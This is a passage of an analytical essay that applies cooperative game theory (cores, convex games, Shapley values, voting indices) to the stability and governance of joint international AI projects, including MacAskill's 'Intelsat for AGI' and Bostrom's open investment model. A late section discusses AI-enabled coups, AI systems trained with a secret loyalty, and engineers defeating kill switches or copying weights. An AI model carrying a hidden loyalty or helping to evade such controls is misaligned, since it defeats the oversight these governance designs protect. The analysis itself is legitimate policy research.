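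This doesn't give a reliable figure for v(S). The investors weren't part of the group that left, so the company's value came from a larger coalition. The founders also couldn't have known how much money would flow into AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They have explained their departure largely by their views on how to develop AI safely, and the company's monetary value doesn't include how much they valued control over how AI was developed. Successful departures are also easier to observe than failed ones or cases where a group considered leaving but stayed.

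The case does offer some evidence about how those left behind react. OpenAI carried on as one organisation, as the delta assumption would predict, though employees bound to a company by contracts and shares may be less likely to scatter than sovereign states. In the "assist clause" of its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with, and help, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Torges reads the clause as an attempt to prevent a race. Leaving would look safer to a group that believed such a promise, since it could expect help instead of a race if it pulled ahead.

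Microsoft has a different kind of exit option. Under terms announced with OpenAI in October 2025, it may pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it keeps rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. If it uses that technology to develop AGI before OpenAI is declared to have achieved AGI, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power.

These terms show how much a contract can determine a partner's standalone value. Microsoft could start with technology from the partnership, whereas a member of Young's consortium would lose access to the shared models. Partners in an international project could decide in advance what a departing member may keep, and a ban on frontier training outside the project would further reduce that member's prospects.

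We can't tell from the announcement how much Microsoft could gain by going alone. Being allowed to build a system doesn't mean that building it would be profitable, and Microsoft got this right in a package that also settled its ownership stake and OpenAI's purchases of cloud computing. Even if Microsoft never trains an AGI by itself, the right to do so strengthens its position whenever the two companies negotiate again.

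## Whether joint AI projects have lasting economies of scale

The right to build a separate AI is worth little to a partner that can't afford to train one. If every additional partner makes a joint project much more productive, small groups have little reason to leave. But if four partners can do nearly everything that ten can, some group of four will always be tempted to leave.

### Convex games

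A game is convex if, for any coalition S inside a larger coalition T and any principal i outside both,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

In words, a newcomer adds at least as much to the larger coalition as to the smaller one. Superadditivity is a weaker condition, requiring only that a newcomer add at least what it could get alone.

Example 1 is convex. Each row of this table shows what one principal adds, and the amounts never fall from left to right.

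| Newcomer | Joins nobody | Joins one partner | Joins both partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 with B, 50 with C | 90 |
| B | 10 | 20 with A, 10 with C | 50 |
| C | 0 | 10 with A, 0 with B | 40 |

Example 2 isn't convex. The first partner brings 20, the second adds 60 and the third adds only 20.

Shapley proved that every convex game has a non-empty core and that the Shapley value is in it (*Notes on N-Person Games VII*, a 1965 memorandum he later published as *Cores of convex games*, 1971). Suppose the principals join in some fixed order and each receives the value it adds on arrival. In a convex game, a principal adds at least as much to a group as it would to any part of that group. Each member of any group therefore receives at least what it would have added if only that group's members had joined, in the same order. These minimum amounts sum to the group's standalone value, so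 the group has no reason to leave. The Shapley value is the average of such divisions over all orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core.

Shapley also showed that these payments by order of joining are the corners of the core. The six orders in Example 1 produce five corners, because two of them give the same payments of 90, 10 and 0. The Shapley value of 60, 25 and 15 is the average of the corners, with 90, 10 and 0 counted twice.

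The core can be non-empty even when a game is not convex. *The Shapley value and average convex games* (1993) describes wider classes of games than the convex ones in which the Shapley value is still in the core. When the partners are identical, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group has a higher value per member than the whole project. This is because averaging any core division over every way of swapping the partners' places gives an equal division that is also in the core. Example 2 fails this test, since a pair gets 40 each and the full group only 33⅓.

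### Joint supply can be cheapest and still unstable

Economists call a service a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Some customers may still want to leave. Faulhaber's 1975 article on cross-subsidies gives an example in which joint supply is cheapest but the core is empty.

For example, suppose three countries each need a secure data centre. A site for one country costs 50, and a second country can use the site's spare capacity for another 10. A third country would overload the power connection, and a new connection costs 40.

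| Countries served together | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 50 | 60 | 100 |

Serving all three countries together costs 100, compared with 110 if two share a site and the other builds its own, and 150 for three separate sites. But any two countries can serve themselves for 60, so by the balancing test a stable agreement can charge the three at most 90 in total, which is 10 less than the project costs. If each pays 33⅓, the last country to join pays less than the 40 it adds to the cost, but each country can claim that one of the others joined last.

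It would also be a mistake to treat a joint project's survival as strong evidence that it is efficient. In *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, Baseman showed that a firm with captive customers may take over competitive markets as well, even when joint production is wasteful. The captive customers then pay more than it would cost to serve them alone. A country whose tax office and hospitals are built around a shared AI may be a captive customer of this kind.

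Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while models behind the frontier face intense competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition among the leading companies, along with economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. Even if they are right about natural monopoly, the owners of a joint project might not stay together.

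### Fixed costs and complementary resources

The best argument that AI projects are convex starts from the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many people use it, whereas the cost of running the model rises with the number of users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note this difference in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which proposes a joint project for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone.

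Suppose a training run costs $6.6 billion, the projected cost of a leading run in 2028. After running costs, countries A, B and C would gain $5 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion from using the model. C can't pay for the run alone. It adds $0.4 billion by joining B, $1.4 billion by joining A, and its full $3 billion by joining A and B together, because their gains already cover the cost of training. A newcomer's contribution rises as the group grows, until the group can pay for the run without the newcomer. After that, the newcomer adds its whole benefit. The game is therefore convex, however many countries join.

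Complementary resources have the same effect. Example 1 is convex because its rewards come from tasks that need particular partners together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes some complementary resources among possible members of a frontier project: Europe has industry and public money, Canada and Britain have researchers, and Japan and South Korea have parts of the chip supply chain. But Australia, Canada and Norway could all host data centres, and once the project has enough sites, another host adds little, like the second data centre owner in Example 3.

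Researchers may be the hardest resource to count. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people from those countries who have long lived in the United States, so it measures how many researchers the partners could try to recruit rather than how many they already have.

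### Diminishing returns

Additional computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements in a language model's predictions. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used to train it. Doubling the computing power would reduce the error by 3% to 4%. A small fall in error can still make a model much more useful, so we can't infer from this how quickly its value levels off.

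A project that has a minimum scale, and diminishing returns beyond it, can be either stable or unstable. For example, suppose six identical partners each have one cluster of chips, and a frontier model needs at least three clusters. In the first case, every partner uses its own full copy of the model. The copy is worth 20 to each partner if three clusters trained it, and the fourth, fifth and sixth clusters add 3, 2 and 1 to that value. Groups of fewer than three partners use an older model worth 2 to each partner.

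The second case is the same, except that each pair of partners in a frontier project spends 3 on coordination. In the third case, the partners sell access to the model and divide the revenue, which is 60 with three clusters, 90 with four, 110 with five and 120 with six.

| Size of group | Value per member, full copies | Full copies, less coordination | Divided revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
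| 3 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 23 | 18½ | 22½ |
| 5 | 25 | 19 | 22 |
| 6 | 26 | 18½ | 20 |

With full copies, the project is stable because no smaller group can give its members 26 each. The game isn't convex, since the third partner adds 56 to the total and the fourth adds only 32. But each later partner improves the model a little for everyone and also gets its own copy, which is enough to keep the project stable.

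In the other two cases the core is empty. Any five partners could leave the second project and get 19 each instead of 18½, and any four could leave the third and get 22½ each instead of 20. Either departure would reduce the total value. An outside subsidy of 3 for the second project, or 15 for the third, would prevent it.

So diminishing returns in training don't break up a project by themselves. They threaten it when the partners divide a benefit that shrinks for each of them as the group grows, such as sales revenue or a lead over their rivals. A medical AI is probably closer to the first case and a military one to the third.

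Coordination overhead can make the best group much smaller. In Eslami's simulation of eight AI agents with partly overlapping skills, a method that added agents only while their benefit outweighed the overhead they added picked about two on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result. Using all eight, with every agent communicating with every other, achieved 38.8%. The simulation assumed both the overlapping skills and the overhead, so its results follow from those assumptions and are not evidence about how governments would work together.

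### Data holders that prefer smaller groups

A shared model can also suit each member less well as the group grows. In *Model-sharing Games* (2021), Kate Donahue and Jon Kleinberg studied players who each hold some data and want a model that makes the smallest possible error on their own population. Pooling data reduces random noise but brings in data from populations that differ from their own.

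In the simplest version, each player wants to estimate an average. If m players pool n records each, the expected squared error for each player is

μ/(mn) + σ²(m − 1)/m,

where μ is the noise in a single record and σ² measures how much the true averages vary between players. A player working alone has an error of μ/n. Pooling is better if n is less than μ/σ², and this threshold doesn't depend on m.

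Suppose μ is 100 and σ² is 4, so the threshold is 25 records. If three hospitals have 10 records each, the error for each hospital is 10 alone, 7 in a pair and 6 in the trio, so all three should pool. If they have 50 records each, the error is 2 alone, 3 in a pair and 3⅓ in the trio, so each should train its own model.

Hospitals of different sizes can want different partners. Suppose hospital A has 200 records and hospitals B and C have 10 each. If all three pool their records and weight each record equally, A's error is 0.504, compared with 0.500 alone. B and C each have an error of about 7.4 in the full group but 7 as a pair, because A's patients dominate the joint estimate. In the stable arrangement, A works alone and B and C work together.

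Donahue and Kleinberg proved that a stable arrangement always exists if each player has one of two amounts of data, however many players there are. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, also from 2021, they showed that a stable arrangement may not be the most accurate one. Its total error is at most nine times the lowest possible, which is a rather loose worst-case guarantee.

They also considered letting each player choose how much weight to give the others' data. A player can then ignore data that would harm its model, so it can't lose accuracy by staying. Separately tuned copies of a shared AI would serve a similar purpose. But the results cover averages and linear regression, whereas a large language model may learn something useful about one country's patients from another country's textbooks.

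### How many partners the frontier requires

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of leading systems by assuming that past growth continues, with costs multiplying by 2.4 each year for training runs and by 1.9 for computing clusters. This table's last column adds a calculation for countries that can each spend $2.5 billion on a training run.

| Year | Leading training run, $ billion | Leading cluster, $ billion | Countries needed to pay for the run |
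|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 2 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 3 |

The number of countries needed to pay for a leading training run rises only because their budgets stay the same. If each country's spending also grew 2.4 times a year, one country could always pay for the run alone. For a coalition's stability, economies of scale last only while the cost of reaching the frontier grows faster than the budgets of the groups that might leave.

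The projections are rough. Abecassis and colleagues repeat the research organisation Epoch AI's warning that such figures need caution, and they cite a much higher forecast from Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion per run by 2026. A single run is also a small part of a programme that has to keep experimenting and build the next model.

They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. The EU would therefore bring roughly half the capacity that bridge powers could pool. A coalition that lost it would be much weaker, and the EU could use that in bargaining. EU members could also form their own coalition, and whether it could reach the frontier would depend mostly on how much they were willing to spend.

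After the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, Leicht estimated that a frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computers to use before the new ones are ready | 25 |
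| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that the computing figures could be far off but thinks they have the right order of magnitude. The $80 billion for political support is about a sixth of the total, and no training-cost projection includes it.

### Whether second place is worth anything

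The *Blueprint* and *The Moonshot* disagree about the value of a partnership that falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would still be useful because it would attract researchers, produce good datasets and build domestic industry. They also point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht answers that the published training costs of such models exclude most of the computing power a developer needs, including what it uses for experiments before the final run.

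Leicht's main argument is that a joint project that ends up second has little value. If countries can buy access to the best models, they should do that and save the money. If they can't, a model some months behind won't protect them from those who have the best one. Leicht grants that such a project still has some value, because it gives its owners secure access for some purposes and weakens the American developers' bargaining position.

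Their disagreement affects how easily a joint project can keep its members, though neither text draws this out. If Leicht is right, a breakaway group too small to reach the frontier gets almost nothing, so a project that needs all its members is fairly safe from internal rivals. If Abecassis and colleagues are right, smaller groups can leave with something useful, so the larger project has to offer them more to stay and may be harder to hold together.

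Members could also leave for an outside offer instead of forming a rival project. Leicht expects the United States to tempt them away one at a time, for example by offering Britain data centres and exemptions from export controls. Such an offer raises a country's standalone value without requiring it to build anything. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, doubting that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably. Each member would in effect pay an exit charge in advance, by committing most of its contribution in a form it couldn't take back, and would lose its stake in the company if it left early.

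### Pooling in Europe

Existing plans differ widely in what members would share. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI", which refers to Europe's particle physics laboratory. RAND proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a business framework covering rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. This is a sensible starting point because economies of scale depend on what the members share. Training a frontier model requires a large minimum scale, and a group doing that together would lose much more by splitting in two than a group that shares safety tests or datasets.

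On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are large data centres for training AI. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that 18 member states are taking part, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion has been committed and that the chips will be American.

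The plan in the *Blueprint* relied on having five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. But according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026), construction is due to begin in 2027, and operators have 18 months from signing a contract to start running the facilities. A facility may be entirely in one country. Countries can agree on separate national sites more easily than on one shared site, but separate sites also make it easier to leave, because a country that leaves can keep its machines.

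### The European Future AI Initiative

A closer example of a shared project began on 2 December 2026. The French presidency announced that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, would pool public computing power and private investment to create a research laboratory (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

Libnanews reports that the first phase is worth more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits. Their contribution includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. The seven countries are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI.

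That would run about 11,400 GPUs around the clock, a little under half the number in Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, and about 0.4% of the number of chips in Leicht's plan. The laboratory intends to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science, so it may not need to match the largest training runs. This kind of work consists of many separate projects, and a few countries could continue some of them if the others left.

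The terms that would determine its stability are still undecided. Libnanews reports that the launch document doesn't specify how many computing hours each country will provide, which sites will supply them or what licences will cover the results. A consortium of states is to own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will choose projects and allocate computing time among them. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* confirms that the countries are still analysing the GPU-hours and setting up the consortium. Neither account mentions voting rules or what a departing member would keep or owe.

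The need for such terms was no surprise. The think tank CFG had said that the European Frontier AI initiative, apparently an earlier version of the plan, would need effective structures for sharing resources. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the initiative was due to launch in late March.

What members contribute affects how easily they could leave. The countries plan to reserve time on public computers instead of building a new data centre, so without an exit rule a departing country could probably take its hours back, but it couldn't take the private partners' money as easily. AMD, Schwarz Digits and the other private partners account for most of the resources in the first phase, so a group of countries planning its own laboratory would need to bring some of them along. A table of standalone values that listed only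 the seven governments would therefore leave out the partners who matter most to that plan. The founders expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027, so they have a few months to agree on exit terms before anyone has much to take away.

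## Whether a majority can take over a single AI

Exit terms cover partners who leave, but a partner can also lose by staying. If a majority controls the only powerful AI, it can direct all the benefits to itself, and the others may not have time to build another.

### Winning and losing coalitions

A simple game describes a contest for control. Each coalition either wins and has a value of 1, or loses and has a value of 0. The grand coalition wins, and a winning coalition still wins if another principal joins it. A veto player is a principal without whom no coalition can win. The engineers in Example 3 are a veto player, but neither data centre owner is.

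A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player, and every division in the core then gives the whole prize to the veto players. Bachrach and colleagues call this a folklore result and state it without proof, but the proof is short.

Suppose x is in the core and principal i has no veto. The others can win without i, so they must receive the whole prize, which leaves i with nothing. If nobody has a veto, then everybody gets nothing, which contradicts the requirement that x hand out the whole prize. So a game without a veto player has an empty core.

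If there are veto players, any division of the whole prize among them is in the core. Every winning coalition includes all of them, so it already has everything it could win. A losing coalition can get nothing by itself. No coalition can therefore do better by breaking away.

The core doesn't determine how several veto players should split the prize, but the nucleolus gives them equal shares, as *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) notes.

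### Three equal partners

Suppose A, B and C have one vote each, and any two votes control an AI worth 100. Nobody has a veto, so the core is empty and, as in Example 2, a partner who is left out can always offer one of the others a better deal. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 100, which takes 150 in total, so an outsider would have to add 50. If the AI is worth more than almost anything else in the world, no outsider will have half its value to give away.

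Bachrach and colleagues give a formula for larger groups. If n equal members vote and a decision needs k votes, the subsidy is (n/k − 1) times the prize. With nine members and a prize of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Votes needed | Subsidy needed | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 4 |
| 7 | About 29 | 3 |
| 8 | 12½ | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

Under unanimity everyone is a veto player, so every division of the prize is stable, even one that gives a single member all of it. But any member can also block any decision. How much this matters depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the AI carries on under its old instructions, a veto helps whoever likes those instructions. If it shuts down, a veto helps whoever can best manage without the AI. So partners might sensibly require nine votes to extend the AI's powers and only three to suspend it. ITER, the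 international fusion project, also mixes rules, weighting its members' votes but requiring unanimity on many issues, according to *lit review of some international organisations*.

In an ordinary parliament, majorities are unstable, which gives the losers some protection because they can hope to join the next one. A shared AI could remove that protection. If A and B win the first vote and order the AI to guard their control, C may never get to make its offer.

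### Majority votes on policy

Majorities can also do damage without anyone planning to take over the AI. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when voters judge policies on two or more scales, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other.

For example, suppose three partners must limit how much their AI may do without asking and how much military work it may take on, each on a scale from 0 to 30. A wants 10 and 10, B wants 20 and 10, and C wants 15 and 18. Each partner votes for whichever policy is closer to its ideal in straight-line distance. They start near the middle.

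| Policy | Distance from A's ideal | From B's ideal | From C's ideal | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 13 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | Starting point |
| 15 and 8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | A and B |
| 23 and 14 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 8.9 | B and C |
| 8 and 23 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 8.6 | A and C |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, yet all three partners prefer the starting policy to the last one. Whoever chooses the proposals can bring about this outcome. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

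Real votes probably don't often wander this far. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that to lead them there, the person setting the agenda must know everyone's preferences and the voters must not look ahead. They also show that moving votes away from the centre is harder the more evenly the voters' ideals are balanced around it. They measure the imbalance by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideals on either side. With three partners the yolk is usually large. Here its radius is about 2.8, more than a quarter of the distance between A's ideal and B's.

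Another remedy, which is easy to adopt, is to put the existing policy to the vote last, so that the final proposal has to beat it. Feld and colleagues note that Anglo-American parliaments normally do this. Under that rule, 8 and 23 would lose to 15 and 13 by three votes to none. But the policy that wins one year becomes the existing policy the next, so three annual meetings could still produce the whole sequence.

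Requiring a larger majority helps too. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, under fairly general conditions, if there are two scales and a change needs more than two thirds of the votes, some policy is unbeatable. With ten scales, the same guarantee requires more than ten elevenths of the votes. An AI's instructions involve far more than two scales, so a two-thirds rule may allow more cycling than its supporters expect. A veto player stops the cycling completely, because nobody can move the policy away from that player's ideal, but the other partners may dislike that policy.

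### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts voting rules for a joint AGI project. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. The plan, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

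| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals have no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include those on the AI's alignment targets, its deployment and the release of its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

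The following results are calculated from these published rules. With 52% of the votes, the United States decides every ordinary matter alone. On major decisions the others together have at most 48%, so the United States is a veto player. No other founder has a veto, because if any one of them refuses, eight founders remain and six are enough. By the theorem about simple games, the only stable division of what is at stake in major decisions gives everything to the United States.

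Any four of the other eight founders can still block a major decision, since only five founders would be left. But each of them is replaceable, like the data centre owners in Example 3. The United States needs five of the eight and can choose the five that will settle for least. If four of them bind themselves to vote together, they become a second veto player, and any split between them and the United States is then stable. MacAskill recommends that other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, to increase their bargaining power.

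The founders' test also protects them more than the two-thirds vote does. If companies and individuals buy the whole 23% and only voting shares count towards the total, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two thirds. It has the same proportion before the project sells any of that 23%, when the partners may be choosing the AI's first alignment targets. Only the need for five other founders' support would then restrain it.

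The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes. If a project adopted this text, one country might be able to set the alignment targets and amend the treaty by itself. This serious omission is probably a drafting mistake, because MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

The American majority on ordinary matters is deliberate. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept less, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the main idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. The partners would therefore need to agree in advance on who decides whether a change to the AI's training is major, because the United States would make that decision if it counted as an ordinary matter.

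### Measuring the founders' power

The Shapley–Shubik index, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in 1954, is the Shapley value of a simple game. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

In a simplified version of the plan, only the nine founders vote. The United States then has about 78% of the votes, so a major decision needs the United States and any five others. The United States is decisive when at least five others arrive before it, that is, when it arrives sixth or later. Its index is therefore 4/9. The other eight share the remaining 5/9 equally, so each has an index of 5/72.

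| Decision among the nine founders | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| Major, with both tests | 44.4% | 6.9% |
| Major, under the draft treaty | 100% | 0% |
| Decrypting the model's weights | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The index and the core give different answers on whether the other eight countries should unite. Uniting would lower their combined share of the index from 55.6% to 50%, leaving the United States with the other 50%. In the core, they get nothing if they act separately but can get anything up to the whole prize if they unite. I would rely more on the core here, because the United States could make a private offer to each country, and the index doesn't account for that.

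A bloc of only four would have an index of 46.7%, or nearly 12% for each member. Most of this gain would come from the four left outside, who would fall to less than 2% each. So a small founder has reason to worry about its fellow founders as well as the United States.

### Rights that no majority can override

Partners can also reduce what a majority can take. Suppose three equal partners under majority rule guarantee each other 20, whatever the vote. One partner alone can then count on 20 and a pair can take 80, as in Example 2, so the necessary subsidy falls from 50 to 20. With a guarantee of 30, the subsidy falls to 5, and a pair that took over would gain only 3⅓ compared with equal shares. With a guarantee of 33⅓, the pair would gain nothing.

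Some rights concern the AI's behaviour instead. One example the draft treaty gives of a limit on the AI's instructions is that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. The treaty also promises countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But two thirds of the votes can change both the AI's instructions and the treaty, so the majority these rights are meant to restrain could repeal them. A right meant to bind a majority needs a stricter amendment rule, such as requiring the consent of every founder.

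The treaty is also temporary. Members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours interim terms because the first AGI project might grow into a world government. Temporary terms avoid fixing rules for a world nobody can yet foresee, but by the time members renegotiate, one side may already control the AI and have little reason to give anything up.

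### Keys, switches and seizure

A government that seizes the computers may ignore the voting rules. MacAskill therefore proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part of the key, so that unlocking them takes at least six of the nine. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions a suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing. A computer picks a curve whose equation has six numbers in it, one of which is the key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the equation and so find the key, but five points reveal nothing about it.

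This rule has no veto player. On paper, the United States can veto the release of the weights, but six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it. American negotiators would probably notice this and could ask for a second layer of encryption that only their own key opens, but that would let the United States lock everyone else out of the stored weights.

Split keys also protect only stored copies. A chip needs usable weights to run the model, so whoever controls a working data centre may be able to copy them unless the hardware prevents it. The plan puts half of the computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries, with kill switches that all the founders' leaders can use. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

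Bostrom (2025) describes a more flexible switch in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Each of M countries regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres run only while at least N messages arrive. With nine countries and N = 7, any three can stop the machines. With N = 4, it takes six. Soldiers who cut the cables would shut the machines down, whereas cutting them would disable a switch that waits for an order to stop. But engineers with enough time could perhaps remove either kind of switch, and if a few countries can stop the machines, they can extort concessions from the rest. If an outside rival is close behind, even a short deadlock could let it catch up.

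Capture may happen without soldiers. In 2025 researchers at Forethought warned that AI could help a small group stage a coup, because leaders who once needed the cooperation of officials and troops could use AI systems instead. Such a group might train the systems to obey it, give them a secret loyalty, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself. A voting table doesn't show this danger, because the people who train the AI may have no votes. Under MacAskill's plan, a private company would train the AI, so the founders would need their own experts inside the company, with access to the training data and the power to stop a training run.

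Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests some suitable protections for a project run by the US government alone, including a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs, emergency pauses that staff as well as leaders can start, and a plan for dealing with power grabs inside the project. An international board would be harder for one government to dismiss, but its members might find it harder to agree on a pause.

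### Relying on shareholders and law

Bostrom's proposed open global investment model builds on company law instead of a new treaty. One or more companies develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell.

Company law normally requires shares of the same class to receive the same dividend, and the owners of a shared AI need this right too. It means that owners with 51% of the votes cannot simply pay themselves all the profits. They can still decide what the AI does, and controlling owners sometimes extract money through contracts between the company and their other businesses.

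The allocation of votes matters as much here as in a treaty. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9.8% in the second and 0.2% in the third, the third class would have a majority of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders who want to keep control have an obvious reason to concentrate them.

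Bostrom argues that the model creates a kind of dual veto, since the company and the host government both have significant power. In simple-game terms, both are veto players, so any split between them is stable. Foreign shareholders and foreign governments have no veto of their own, but they get dividends, some votes and the power to regulate the AI in their countries. MacAskill's plan gives less to private investors, but it lets four foreign governments stop a change to the AI's alignment targets.

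Bostrom replies that his model is closer to what exists and needs little public money. He also thinks it would spread ownership more widely than an American state project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison leaves out projects involving several governments, such as MacAskill's.

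The model's main weakness is that the host government can change the law. Bostrom accepts that an AGI company may be more vulnerable to nationalisation than a defence contractor, because it could earn enormous profits while employing few people. His defences include treaties, data centres abroad and the country-operated switches. He also expects rich and influential Americans who own shares to oppose a seizure. This last defence seems plausible while the government needs those shareholders' support, but an AI that could replace officials and soldiers would weaken it when foreign owners needed it most.

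Each plan could include parts of the other. A treaty project could use company law to protect each member's dividends, and an AGI company could give foreign governments a veto over its alignment targets. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. But even if a company made its AI obey instructions perfectly, it would still have to decide whose instructions the AI should obey.

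## Whether stability gets easier with more participants

If the AI should obey everyone, it has billions of principals and far more possible coalitions. Three dissatisfied pairs were enough to empty the core in Example 2, but a larger group can still be stable, depending mostly on what its members are sharing.

### Markets with many traders

Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that as the number of traders grows, free bargaining leaves only the outcomes of a competitive market. In such a market each good has one price, supply equals demand, and nobody can afford anything they would prefer to what they have. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of this in 1963 for economies that start with one trader of each type and grow to two of each, then three, and so on.

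For example, suppose each chip country owns 100 hours of computing time and each talent country owns 100 hours of engineers' time. A country that uses c hours of computing and e hours of engineering gets √(c × e). If there is one country of each type, they can get 100 together but each gets nothing alone, so every division of the 100 is in the core.

With a second country of each type, a stable division must give countries of the same type the same amount. Otherwise, the worse-treated chip country and the worse-treated talent country would receive less than 100 between them, so they could do better by leaving together.

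The newcomers also allow new kinds of coalition. Suppose each chip country gets 40 and each talent country gets 60. Two chip countries and one talent country together receive 140. On their own they would have 200 hours of computing and 100 of engineering, worth about 141.4, so they leave. Each further pair of countries allows coalitions that rule out more divisions.

| Countries of each type | What each chip country can get in the core |
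|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 2 | 41.4 to 58.6 |
| 3 | 44.9 to 55.1 |
| 10 | 48.7 to 51.3 |
| 100 | 49.9 to 50.1 |

In a competitive market, an hour of computing would trade for an hour of engineering and every country would get 50. That outcome is in the core however many countries there are, while other outcomes gradually drop out of it as the number of countries grows.

Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, showed that the core and the market outcomes are exactly the same if the traders form a continuum, like the points on a line, so that no single trader has any influence. To find the prices that support a division in the core, he considered every trade that would make some trader better off than the division does. No mixture of these trades can balance, with the traders giving up exactly as much of each good as they receive, because those traders could then form a coalition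 and carry it out. There must therefore be prices at which every one of these trades costs more than the trader can afford, so the division is a market outcome.

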